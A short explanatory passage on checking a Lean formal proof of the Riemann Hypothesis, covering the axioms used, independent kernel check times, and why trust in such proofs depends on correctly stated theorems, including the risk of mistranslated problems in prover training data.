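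Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged many of the checks on the day of the release. The main theorem relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent kernel took 28 minutes to check the whole proof, and another took just over three. Older versions of two checkers didn't support one feature of the proof and stopped without a verdict, which Sutherland recorded as neither a pass nor a failure.

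People could trust the result without reading the 17 million lines, but they had to agree on what the theorem meant. For a famous conjecture, experts had settled that in advance. A developer who trains a prover on thousands of automatically translated problems can't check each statement as carefully, and the kernel will accept a proof of a mistranslated problem just as it would any other proof.
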